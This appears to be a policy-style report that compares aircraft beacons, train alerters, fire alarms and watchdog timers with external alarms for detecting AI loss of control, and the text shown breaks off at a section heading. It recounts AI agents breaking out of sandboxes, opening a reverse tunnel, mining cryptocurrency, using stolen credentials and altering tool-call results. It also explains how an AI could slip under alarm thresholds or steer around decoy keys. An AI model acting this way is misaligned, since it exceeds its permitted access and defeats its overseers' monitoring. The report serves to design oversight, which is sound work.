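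### How often aircraft beacons work

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) searched Australian accident records from 1993 to 2012 for crashes violent enough to set off a beacon, such as collisions with terrain, ditchings and forced landings. Where it could, it excluded aircraft that did not have to carry one. That left 1,691 accidents, but the ATSB could confirm a beacon on board in only 417. About 40% of those beacons activated. For another 24%, the records did not show whether the beacon activated, so the true rate could be as high as 64%. The ATSB estimates that it is between 40% and 60%.

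That estimate is rough, and the 417 accidents are probably not typical, since ATSB often lacked details of accidents it had not investigated. An activated beacon may go unheard, as the one in Alaska did. After digital beacons became compulsory in Australia in 2009, the share known to have activated rose to 52%, but that figure covers only 29 accidents. Mid-air collisions, in-flight break-ups and other especially violent accidents had the lowest activation rates, down to about 20%.

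Other counts vary even more. Flight Safety Foundation reports a review of 30 years of records at ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in which 173 crashed aircraft had beacons and only 39 of those beacons (23%) activated correctly. *Effectiveness of Emergency Locator Transmitters (ELT)* (2024), from the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority (GCAA), cites a Canadian study that found a 74% success rate in accidents between 2003 and 2008. Only 13% of that study's 1,301 cases had enough information to judge, however, and people had switched on some of the beacons by hand. In the Emirates, rescuers received no signal in five of seven accidents, though one of the five aircraft had no beacon. These studies cover different accidents and define success differently, so the gap between 23% and 74% is weak evidence of whose beacons are better.

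Even when a beacon works, rescuers often learn of the emergency some other way first. The ATSB also looked at 442 aviation emergencies that Australian rescuers handled between June 1999 and December 2012. A beacon gave the first warning in 68 of them, or 15%, and in about half of those another aircraft, not a satellite, picked up the signal. Reports from worried third parties and radio calls from pilots were both more common first warnings. Rescuers saved 52 people in the 68 cases, about four a year.

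### Why they fail

Some beacons fail to switch on in a crash. When a light aircraft crashed in Queensland in 2001, its fairly new beacon did not switch on until the next day, as a truck lowered the wreckage onto a hangar floor. The beacon had been installed facing the wrong way, and its switch, which sensed impacts along only one axis, had not detected the crash. In other crashes, the pilot had forgotten to arm the beacon or its battery was flat. After a 1998 crash, the ATSB found the beacon undamaged, armed and connected, and it worked normally when tested, so nobody could explain why it had not switched on.

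In other crashes the transmitter survives but the signal cannot get out. In May 2013 an air ambulance helicopter crashed in the dark just after takeoff, about one nautical mile from the runway at Moosonee, Ontario. Its beacon still worked, but the antenna had broken. A search aircraft took more than five hours to find the wreck, and all four people on board died. *Air transportation safety recommendation A16-03* (2016), from Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), points out that the design rules were strict for the transmitter but much weaker for its wiring and antenna. The fuselage can also block the signal if the aircraft comes to rest upside down.

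Fire and water destroy beacons too. After a survivable crash in New South Wales in 1999, fire burned the beacon, and searchers took two days to find the wreck. One of the two people on board had died of his injuries while waiting for rescue. At the time of the ATSB report, fixed aircraft beacons, unlike those on ships, did not have to be waterproof, which may be why the Norfolk Island beacon transmitted only once.

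NASA tested some of these weaknesses in 2015 by dropping three old Cessnas from a gantry, each carrying several beacons. According to *Emergency Locator Transmitter System Performance During Three Full-Scale General Aviation Crash Tests*, most of the beacons worked. Antenna cables came loose in some installations where the testers had deliberately ignored good practice, and a few beacons failed for unknown reasons. NASA recommended stiffer mountings, slack in the cable and a cheap fireproof sleeve. It had earlier estimated from crash reports that about 58 people a year died because beacons failed, a rough figure because it depends on who would have survived with a faster rescue.

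The industry tightened its standards for cables, antennas and crash tests in December 2018, and the US aviation regulator followed in March 2019. The TSB considers the problem formally resolved. Most of the accident data predate the new standards and so cannot show how much the changes help in real crashes.

### Transmitting before impact

Two airliner losses showed how hard it can be to find a wreck or recover its flight recorders, a problem that a tougher antenna could not solve. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic. Searchers spotted possible wreckage the next day but did not recover the flight recorders, about 4,000 metres down, until May 2011. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, with 239 people on board, and searchers have never found the main wreck.

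Flight 370 carried four distress beacons, according to the official *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)*. Only one, which was fixed to the airframe and activated by sudden deceleration, could have reacted to the crash itself. Another was kept in a cupboard and had to be switched on by hand. The other two were packed in life rafts and would start only after someone had deployed the raft and it touched water. No rescue agency or aircraft reported a relevant signal from any of them. Even if the fixed beacon did activate, its radio signal would barely have travelled once it was underwater.

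ICAO's answer was autonomous distress tracking, in which an aircraft reports its position as soon as it appears to be in trouble. ICAO left the choice of technology open, and the major manufacturers chose a new type of beacon connected to the aircraft's flight systems. Sindou lists the conditions that trigger it:

- unusual pitch, bank or yaw
- flying too fast or too slowly, or stalling
- an unusual altitude or dangerous closeness to the ground
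- loss of all engines
- loss of electrical power, or disconnection of the beacon

Fire or loss of cabin pressure may also trigger the beacon. It starts transmitting within five seconds and sends its position every five seconds for the first two minutes, every ten seconds until the fifth minute and every 28.5 seconds after that. The basic model does not have to survive a crash, because it does most of its job before impact, but sturdier versions keep transmitting from the wreck.

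The rule requires a report at least once a minute, which puts the crash site within about six nautical miles of the last position. In Flight Safety Australia's *Fruits of tragedy*, an Airbus specialist said the industry chose that interval using data from more than 50 past incidents. According to a 2018 paper for ICAO, which GCAA summarises, six nautical miles may still be too wide an area in mountains.

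Flight 370 also raised the question of sabotage, because many people think someone on board deliberately disabled the transponder and the automatic reporting system. According to Flight Safety Australia, nobody can switch the new Airbus beacon off once it is triggered. It has its own navigation receiver and its own battery, which Sindou says must last more than 370 minutes. The beacon can cancel an alert when the triggering condition ends, but this does not let the crew switch it off as long as they cannot fake the end of the emergency.

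This protection starts only when something triggers the beacon. Sindou's list of triggers does not include a disabled transponder or an unexplained change of course, so a saboteur who flew smoothly and left the power on might not set off the beacon for hours. It should start transmitting once the fuel ran out and the engines stopped. On a flight like 370, it would probably have shown searchers where the aircraft came down but might not have warned anyone in time to intervene.

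The requirement took effect on January 1, 2025, after several delays. It covers aircraft over 27 tonnes that received their first airworthiness certificate on or after January 1, 2024. Older airliners are exempt, although Flight Safety Foundation's *Australia Releases Final Report on MH370 Search* (2017) says that Australia's final report on the search for flight 370 called for automatic tracking in existing fleets too. Airbus began fitting the new beacons in April 2023 and had delivered about 110 aircraft with them by mid-February 2024. AviationPros' *GADSS-Compliant ARTEX ELT 5000 Certified on Boeing 787 Aircraft* (2025) reports approval for the Boeing 787, with the 767 and 777 expected to follow.

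Since October 2025, Cospas-Sarsat has fed the positions into a shared database that rescuers, air traffic controllers and airlines can consult. An aircraft in distress may still be flying, so rescuers are supposed to contact air traffic control and watch for a cancellation while they prepare a search. Sindou says crews and ground staff have too often switched on the new beacons by mistake since 2023.

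### Beacons and recorders that detach

Some aircraft carry a beacon that separates in a crash, much as a ship's beacon floats free. Sensors detect the impact and eject the unit, which may float, making its antenna more likely to stay above water. A deployable flight recorder combines the beacon with a crash-protected memory, so searchers who follow the signal also recover the data. Military aircraft have used such recorders for decades.

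Detachable recorders would have been useful after the Air France crash, when investigators found floating debris within days but waited almost two years for the recorders. ICAO has since required new airliner designs to include a way to recover the recorded data without a long search of the seabed. Options include a detachable recorder or transmitting the data during the emergency. Conventional recorders still rely on underwater sound beacons, whose required battery life has risen from 30 to 90 days.

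Ejection does not help if the trigger fails. In a 2017 accident in the United Arab Emirates, the aircraft came down too gently to set off the crash sensor of its deployable beacon, and the crew did not use the manual switch. A detachable unit is also a hazard because it could come off in normal flight.

### Design rules for an AI alarm

An AI alarm could borrow several features from these beacons. It would need its own power supply, checked regularly because a backup battery can go flat unnoticed. It would also need its own channel, with every part of the route to the receiver protected. For years, aviation regulators required tough transmitters but accepted fragile cables.

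Where possible, a physical measurement should trigger the alert. Water pressure activates a sinking ship's beacon, so nobody has to decide that the ship is sinking, and a faulty reading on the bridge cannot stop the beacon. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are probably outgoing network traffic and the power its computers draw.

Finally, the alarm should transmit while it still works. OpenAI's monitoring tool could have done so on July 19, before agents read the credentials for its sensors. As with distress tracking, triggering early means that some alerts will be for emergencies that resolve themselves.

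### Where the comparison with AI fails

A crash produces forces that almost never occur in normal flight, but many AI incidents leave the hardware running normally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from working computers, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The evidence is mostly in network traffic and logs, and somebody has to interpret it, as OpenAI's staff did when they decided that the port sweep on June 27 was harmless. A fire or flood in a data centre is much more like a crash, and a beacon could work well for those, but it would report the loss of the computers, not what the AI had been doing.

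An AI system might also deliberately avoid setting off an alarm. A one-axis switch is tolerable in a beacon because the direction of a crash doesn't depend on how the switch is designed. But an intruder who knew that an alarm went off above a certain rate of data transfer could copy the data more slowly, and a capable AI system might do the same. Past performance is therefore weaker evidence for an AI alarm than for a beacon. If beacons activate in half of all crashes, they will probably activate in about half of similar crashes next year, but an AI alarm that caught every careless agent could still miss the first one that tried to avoid it.

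Martínez-Heredia and colleagues note that commercial ships must carry a distress beacon and a separate security alert system for hostile acts such as piracy. The security system silently alerts the authorities, but only if a crew member recognises the danger and presses a button. That works when the crew and the attackers are different people. A similar system would not work for an AI developer that is compromised without knowing it, because nobody inside would have a reason to send an alert.

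Aviation engineers also have far more experience to use when setting thresholds. They could examine dozens of well-documented flights and drop aircraft onto a test site to see which beacons worked. AI companies can stage break-ins to test their own alarms, which is a reasonable substitute for the crash tests, but they have only a few months of public incident records.

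## Automatic triggers placed outside the AI developer

When an AI system escapes its limits, a crash switch may have nothing to detect on the computers running the system. But the system usually has to reach something outside those computers to do harm, and someone other than the developer can often record that contact.

An alarm of roughly this kind has already gone off. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an AI agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, which led the Alibaba-linked team to meet urgently early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and when the researchers compared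 the firewall's timestamps with their own records, the suspicious traffic coincided with moments when the agent was running code. Nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency or probe the network. The agent had also opened a reverse tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that can let an outside machine past the firewall.

The firewall sent alerts before the researchers suspected anything. The alerts were not enough to identify the cause, because an ordinary break-in would have produced much the same ones. Since the team had ties to the cloud company, the case is better evidence for separate detection systems than for separate ownership of them.

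The table lists eight possible locations for a trigger. An inference provider is a company that runs a trained model for customers and returns the model's answers.

| Vantage point | What it can record | What could set off an alert | What it misses | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Customer identity, computing load, power, firewall events | The firewall cuts off a machine | Harm that looks like ordinary paid work | Low, unless the developer owns the data centre |
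| Network boundary | Source, destination, volume and timing of traffic | A connection to an address that is not on an approved list | Misuse of approved connections | The developer usually writes the list |
| Inference provider | Accounts, number and size of requests, sometimes their content | Use far outside an account's normal pattern | Models that run elsewhere | Total, if the developer is the provider |
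| Deployer's audit log | Each action an agent takes through a software tool | An action outside agreed limits | Incidents in the developer's own laboratory | Low, if the deployer controls the recording |
| Decoy credential | Attempts to use a key that has no legitimate user | A single attempt | Intruders who leave the key alone | Low, if an outsider issues the key |
| Other agents | Messages and code they receive | A message that matches a known attack | Anything that happens elsewhere | Low |
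| Affected third parties | Intrusions and damage on their own systems | Their own security alarms | Usually, who is responsible | None |
| Public sources | Posted conversations, public code, incident databases | Mostly an analyst's judgement | Private systems | None |

### Cloud companies and data centres

A cloud company could check who its customers are, examine what they do, or watch for unusual patterns in their computing use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider all three in *Position* and find problems with each. Critics say strict identity checks are incompatible with privacy rules. Content checks require inspecting customers' work, even if an automated filter keeps logs only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. A surge in computing use might reveal someone using AI to hunt for software flaws, but legitimate customers' use also surges.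 The researchers find the methods most promising in combination.

Goemans and colleagues are concerned with dangerous customers. Computing load is probably an even weaker clue when the customer is an AI developer, whose normal use is huge and irregular. When ROME was diverting processors to mining, it was detected through its network traffic rather than its computing load.

Power readings are harder to fake than a software log, but they are imprecise. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and puts monitoring the energy of individual requests in the least ready category, "speculative". Data centres have power meters, but none of the major providers in the study offers readings for individual requests. A meter for a whole building would still be useful if a developer had announced that it had shut down a cluster of machines, because a steady power draw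 would show that something was still running.

Developers have good reason to object to close monitoring by a cloud company. Their training runs are among their most valuable trade secrets, and the cloud company may sell a competing model. Some customers also use confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even from the machine's operator. Goemans and colleagues doubt that inspecting such workloads on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

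These objections are strong against reading a customer's work but much weaker against a trigger that uses connection records. Operators already need many of those records for billing and security, and encrypting a message does not normally hide its destination or size. The alert could contain only a rule number, a machine number and a time, which would reveal little to a competitor.

### Traffic leaving the deployment

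The network boundary is probably the best place for a first trigger, because the rules there can be simple. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs agents in sandboxes during training. Each task has a list of permitted destinations, such as a particular software registry, and a filter rejects all other traffic. The paper warns that these access controls are not a general defence against attacks such as triggering bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The filter itself runs in the kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could probably disable it. A trigger that alerts an outside receiver should therefore sit on separate equipment, further from the agent.

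*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes a simpler check. As each sandbox starts, a small program tries to connect to three internal cloud addresses that should be out of reach. If any connection succeeds, the run fails immediately. The check has a yes-or-no result and tests the barrier instead of the agent's behaviour, so it can expose a hole before an agent finds it. A similar check that tried to reach an ordinary website would have shown that Anthropic's supposedly offline test machines were connected to the internet. Because the check runs only at startup, it would miss a hole that opens later, but the operator could repeat it every few minutes.

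Approved connections are the main weakness. The *Arctic-SWE* sandboxes can still reach a server that supplies software packages, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a server of that kind in July. A monitor at the edge of the network would have recorded the traffic as coming from a machine that was allowed to use the internet. The package server therefore needs its own, shorter list of allowed destinations. Even then, an agent could send data slowly through a site on the list.

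The developer also normally writes the list of permitted destinations. DeepSeek's system can change the permissions during a task. This is convenient for training, but it would let anyone who had taken over the developer's controls approve a new destination before using it. An outside operator would need its own copy of the list and a delay or second approval before changes take effect.

### Companies that run the model

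The most capable AI models need expensive hardware. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said a frontier system needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few companies offer such capacity, so an escaped agent that relied on a frontier model for its reasoning would probably have to send its requests to one of them. The director called monitoring traffic to those companies "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

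That is one expert's opinion, and the study rates the method's feasibility as only medium. Ordinary software sends the same kind of traffic all day, so an outsider would notice only unusual volume or timing. The inference provider is better placed because it can link requests to an account.

Many of the necessary records already exist. Ansari finds commercial technology in use for 15 of the 20 mechanisms, including counting each request's size and tracing requests to accounts. According to the vendor documents Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud had an abuse-monitoring programme that covered some of Anthropic's Claude models. Google was therefore already monitoring the use of another company's model, which is close to what an independent trigger requires. But the programme is designed to detect abuse by customers, and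 nothing in Ansari's account suggests that its alerts go to a public authority.

A developer that runs its own model also holds all the inference records, and an intruder could tamper with them. Ansari concludes that none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates.

Privacy is a serious obstacle to these triggers because people put medical questions, legal problems and business plans into their requests. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to retain none of their data. Replacing names with pseudonyms may not be enough, as Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people from pseudonymized data. A trigger could use only the account, the time and the amount of computing, but it would then be hard to distinguish a runaway agent from a busy customer.

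No provider can see an open-weight model running on somebody's own machine. *Signals in the Noise* says such a system leaves almost no outside traces, and cites an analysis of 8,608 online collections of open-weight models with weakened safety features, downloaded 43.1 million times. One interviewee was not very worried because models on hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". That was reasonable for small models in early 2026, but small models keep improving and some people own more powerful machines, so it is a poor basis for a lasting alarm system.

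### Deployers' audit logs

Deployers can record what an agent does, which is often more useful than recording what it writes. Agents use software tools to take actions such as sending an email or making a payment, and the program that connects the model to these tools usually passes every action through one point. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, place a recorder there and apply fixed rules to the log. These rules always give the same verdict for the same log and settings. For example, an email assistant may write only to addresses on a list. Other rules cap payments, forbid destructive actions without permission, or limit how often an agent may repeat an action.

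On three sets of test tasks, the rules caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. When the researchers changed the software to record permissions and security-relevant details in a structured form, this share rose to 79.8%, and the false-positive rate only from 6.7% to 7.4%. A deployer can therefore improve detection considerably by keeping better records, without a more capable monitor.

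The scheme is meant for insurance, so a user has to notice a problem and file a claim before anyone checks the log. A deployer could run the same rules continuously. The bigger difficulty is that the design assumes the recording software records accurately and that the agent cannot alter it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face breach which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The recorder should therefore run where the agent has no access. If the developer supplies the recording software, the deployer still relies on the developer.

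A deployer's log also covers only that deployer's agents, so it would have been no help in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks real but opens nothing. Security teams leave them where an intruder is likely to search. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so a single attempt is enough to raise an alarm, and whoever receives it does not have to work out what the intruder wanted.

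If a company other than the developer issues a decoy key and runs the login service, any attempt to use the key alerts that company directly. A few decoys among the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July might have alerted an outsider, but only if the agents had tried to use them. Agents had used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, so such an attempt is plausible.

A careful intruder might recognise the trap. The cybersecurity director in *Signals in the Noise* expected an AI agent inside an institution to start by mapping the security tools, which the director called "digital landmines", and then to use only approved software. The developer also has to help, because someone must plant the keys among the real ones, and an insider who knows which keys were planted can remove them. The issuer could vary the keys and have a small outside team place them, but that team would need access to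 sensitive systems.

### Other agents and the people affected

AI agents increasingly interact with other agents and could report incidents they encounter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that passes malicious code or instructions to another. The company running the first agent may never see the effect on the second. Such reports could be especially valuable for locally run models, since no cloud company or inference provider monitors them.

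A reporting agent could send an alert automatically when a message matches a known attack. But agents can also produce large numbers of convincing false reports, which an attacker could use to distract investigators from a real incident. If the agent is anonymous, there may be little for anyone to follow up. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing reporting systems were designed for people, and that governments and companies were not committed to responding to the reports that civil-society databases collected.

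Victims don't need access to the developer to detect an incident. Hugging Face, for example, caught OpenAI's agents with its own monitoring. But many victims lack such monitoring, and even a good alarm on a victim's system goes off only after an agent has reached that system.

People still notice many failures that automatic monitors don't detect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues took their 38.3% figure from this study, which they cite under Yan's name. According to the study, the rate was probably higher for AI services because nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted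 from tools built for other kinds of service. Users were often the ones to report that a model was giving bad answers.

The figure does not measure how often outsiders noticed first, because the people who reported incidents included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Most of the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail involved poor performance or failed deployments, not a loss of control. The figure still suggests that an alarm built for familiar faults will miss many new ones, and that a receiver should accept reports from people as well as machines.

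### What public sources can reveal

*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, is the most direct study of whether outsiders could detect a loss of control from open sources. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in fields including AI security, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. It identifies 12 observable traces and rates the feasibility of monitoring them as high for five, medium for six and low for one.

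The researchers gave the low rating to unexpected outside connections and copying across computer systems, which are among the clearest signs that an agent has escaped. They would raise it to high if regulators had access to the data. Of the five traces that are easy to monitor, they rated only two as having high value for detection, which were user-posted conversations in which a model resists instructions or manipulates people, and output that is far too thorough or sophisticated for the task. The other three are public code, incident databases, and institutional records such as budgets and purchases, which are likely to reveal a problem slowly.

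Posted conversations have produced the most evidence so far. The study cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected more than 183,000 of them from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, and the monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold in that time. People choose what to post, so part of the rise may reflect wider use or greater interest in such behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* also cautions that these were oddities in conversations and logs, not evidence of AI systems operating on their own.

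The researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods against real incidents, because there were no confirmed cases of loss of control at the time. They also conclude that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later would make a useful first test. Its clearest traces were network connections and intrusions recorded in private logs, which suggests that the low rating for public monitoring was realistic.

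The study's most useful evidence on automatic triggers may be a security engineer's comment about years of trying to flag unusual behaviour on servers and in browsers: "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats worked better. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a rule about which machines they may contact is likely to keep working longer than one that depends on interpreting what they write.

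### Writing a rule that a machine can apply

Legal definitions of an incident are poor automatic triggers because they require judgement. California's law, for example, refers to "materially increased catastrophic risk", which no instrument can measure. Chen and colleagues describe a rule that a machine can apply because it specifies what to count, over what period, and the level that triggers an alert. One Microsoft monitor raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail over 60 minutes.

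Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, similarly criticizes the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on duty may be unable to tell whether an event qualifies, especially if no expert in the threatened industry is available. Ortega instead proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a system, explaining why it is not a serious threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovery.

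This gives staff more guidance, but a person still has to decide whether a claim is weaker than before. It also rewards developers for making few claims. Ortega suggests that a government body review the documents to prevent this. The proposal relies on the developer to discover and report the event and does not settle how to treat open-weight models.

The nuclear rules that Ortega uses as a model are closer to an automatic trigger. US nuclear plants must report events that result in the "manual or automatic actuation" of certain safety systems, including the reactor protection system and emergency core cooling. The operator does not first have to decide whether the reactor was in danger. Activation is a physical event with a definite time, and it shows that either the plant's instruments detected an abnormal condition or its staff judged the situation abnormal.

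An AI version of the rule would require a report when, for example, a firewall cuts off a test machine or an operator uses an emergency shutdown. It would have to exclude routine protections, because the rule suits safety systems that should hardly ever operate. DeepSeek's filter presumably rejects traffic many times a day when agents try the wrong software registry, and if each rejection sent an alert, the receiver would soon start ignoring them.

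Tampering with the safety systems would defeat such a rule. The nuclear regime partly addresses this problem by also requiring operators to report some failures of safety equipment. In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut plant notified the regulator that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown would occur. An AI rule should likewise cover a firewall that has stopped filtering.

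The following triggers are illustrations. Nobody has tested them, and the five-minute limit is only an example.

| Illustrative trigger | Exact condition | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken isolation | A machine on the register of offline machines completes one connection to any address outside the developer's network | The network operator |
| Safety system used or missing | The outer firewall disconnects a training or test machine, automatically or by hand, or stops filtering for more than five minutes while such a machine is running | The cloud operator |
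| Decoy used | Anyone submits a decoy key to its issuer's login service, even once, outside a drill that the receiver has approved in advance | The company that issued the key |

The first trigger would probably have caught Anthropic's accidental break-ins months earlier if the register had listed the test machines as offline. It would have missed the start of OpenAI's incident because the agents reached the internet through a server that was allowed online, though a decoy might have caught them later. The second trigger would have worked in the Alibaba case only if the firewall had disconnected the servers instead of just flagging their traffic. None of the three would have caught the visa applications or the false murder tip, because those models had permission to use the internet and sent ordinary forms to public websites.

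All three also require someone to state in advance what is normal, such as which machines are offline and which belong to a test, and usually only the developer knows this. A developer that wanted to avoid alerts could leave machines off the register, and a careless one could forget to update it. The operator can check part of the register against the machines it can see on the network. It can also treat any unlisted machine as offline until the developer declares otherwise, so that a forgotten machine would cause an unnecessary alert instead of a missed one.

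## Alarms that go off when a signal stops

The triggers described so far work only if something keeps running long enough to send the alert. The opposite design uses a timer somewhere else that raises the alert when the sender's regular heartbeat signals stop, so destroying the sender sets off the alarm. Railways, fire protection and computing have used this design for decades, and their experience shows where it goes wrong.

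### Trains, fire alarms and watchdogs

US locomotives carry a vigilance device called an alerter, which restarts a timer whenever the driver moves the throttle, works a brake, or sounds the horn or bell. If the timer runs out, an alarm sounds, and if the driver still does nothing, the brakes stop the train. For all but the slowest trains, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. The interval is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. At both speeds the train covers two-thirds of a mile in that time, so the rule in effect limits how far the train travels between the driver's last action and the alarm.

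On August 17, 2014, two freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. The NTSB found that the crew of the southbound train had fallen asleep. Their alerter should have shown a visual alarm for ten seconds and then added a sound for another ten, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). But the locomotive had a horn sequencer, which automatically sounds the signal for road crossings after one push of a pedal. According to a safety advisory in the Federal Register (2015), the sequencer could reset the alerter's timer without any action by the driver. The NTSB's acting chairman said, in remarks published by the trade magazine ISHN, that the alerters were treating automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

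An older design, a pedal that the driver holds down, failed in a similar way near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003. The driver had a heart attack, the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal down, and seven people died. German-style devices require the driver to release the pedal briefly about every 30 seconds, because a changing signal is harder to produce by accident than a constant one.

A monitored fire alarm can tell a fault from a fire. In a common wired design, the control panel sends a small current past the detectors and back through a resistor at the end of the circuit. A detector that senses smoke lets more current flow, and the panel sounds the fire alarm. A cut wire stops the current, and the panel reports a fault. The panel also sends regular signals to a monitoring company. If one is missed, the company usually calls the building's owner, not the fire brigade. Similarly, an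 AI receiver should probably treat silence as a loss of contact that somebody must investigate at once, not as proof of an incident.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside many computers. The main program has to reset this hardware counter regularly. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer. A classic mistake is to let a background routine reset the counter, because that routine can keep running long after the main program has frozen. Careful programmers reset it from the main program, and only after checking that each important task has advanced.

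The alerter and the watchdog are both inside the machine they protect. For an AI system whose developer has failed, the outside receiver has to run the timer, as the fire alarm's monitoring company does.

### How long the receiver should wait

The basic algorithm needs two settings, the interval T between heartbeats and the number k of missed beats that raises the alarm:

1. When a valid heartbeat arrives, the receiver sets its count of missed beats to zero.
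2. Each time a heartbeat fails to arrive on schedule, the receiver adds one to the count.
3. When the count reaches k, the receiver raises the alarm.

Networks lose messages even when the sender is fine. If each heartbeat has a probability p of getting lost, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance of losing k particular beats in a row is p^k. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so with T in seconds:

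false alarms per year ≈ (31,536,000 ÷ T) × p^k

With a heartbeat every 60 seconds and a 1% loss rate, the sender transmits 525,600 heartbeats a year, which gives these results:

| Missed beats before the alarm (k) | False alarms per year | Delay after a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5,300 | Up to 1 minute |
| 2 | About 53 | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 3 | About 0.5 | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 4 | About 0.005, or one in 190 years | 3 to 4 minutes |

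Each extra minute of waiting makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. The choice of k matters more when a receiver monitors many senders. With 1,000 senders, it would get about five false alarms a year at k = 4 and more than 50,000 at k = 2.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) simulated AI agents that lose their access when heartbeats stop. The simulation ran 100 agents through 100 intervals, dropped 10% of the heartbeats at random, and cut an agent off after four misses in a row. The formula predicts that an agent would wrongly lose access 0.01% of the time, but the simulated figure was 0.15%. The difference is about what one would expect if some agents missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to fall back on. An alarm has a similar start-up problem, so the receiver should start counting when a sender registers, not when its first heartbeat arrives. Otherwise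 it would never notice a sender that failed before transmitting anything. Sending every heartbeat by two separate routes reduced the simulated figure to 0.01%.

### When many senders go quiet together

The formula does not hold when one fault blocks every heartbeat until somebody repairs it. Several large organisations had outages like this in November 2026.

On November 13, a technician was installing a router for the US air traffic control network at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The main fibre line had an undetected defect. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, the technician went ahead despite difficulties, and too much traffic went through a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the network became unstable at 17 of the country's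 22 regional control centres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that departures were halted from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m.

If a link carrying one heartbeat a minute went down for that long, the receiver would miss 285 in a row. If each heartbeat independently had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of that would be 1 in 10^570. Raising k far enough to ignore such an outage would mean waiting almost five hours to learn of a real disaster. Some of the air traffic network's radio and radar feeds kept working, so an occasional heartbeat might have got through.

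A more realistic estimate adds the outages separately:

false alarms per year ≈ (31,536,000 ÷ T) × p^k + outages per year that last longer than k × T seconds

If a link has two outages a year that last more than four minutes, the expected number of false alarms with k = 4 is about 2 a year, not 0.005. Raising k to 6 would hardly help if the outages last for hours.

The other November failures had different causes. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down because of a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence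 of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

Even an ordinary fault can silence many senders at once. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received reports of the Microsoft failure from 74 countries and territories within about an hour, according to Global Times' *US tech outages*, which cites the Associated Press. A security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) says many everyday services depend on a handful of cloud, identity and payment platforms. If 50 AI developers sent their heartbeats through one such platform, its failure would give the receiver 50 false alarms within minutes.

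If fifty unrelated senders fall silent together, the cause is probably a network fault, perhaps in the receiver's own connection, which it should check first. But the receiver can't ignore the alarms, because an intruder could wait for a large outage and use it as cover. Its staff would have to contact each developer some other way, which might take hours.

Outages may also be getting more common. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, largely because AI models now find so many. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives, thinks pressure to install fixes quickly contributed to some of the November failures, but has no inside knowledge of them. If that is right, estimates based on earlier outage rates would overstate a heartbeat alarm's reliability.

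### Silent agents and agents that keep reporting

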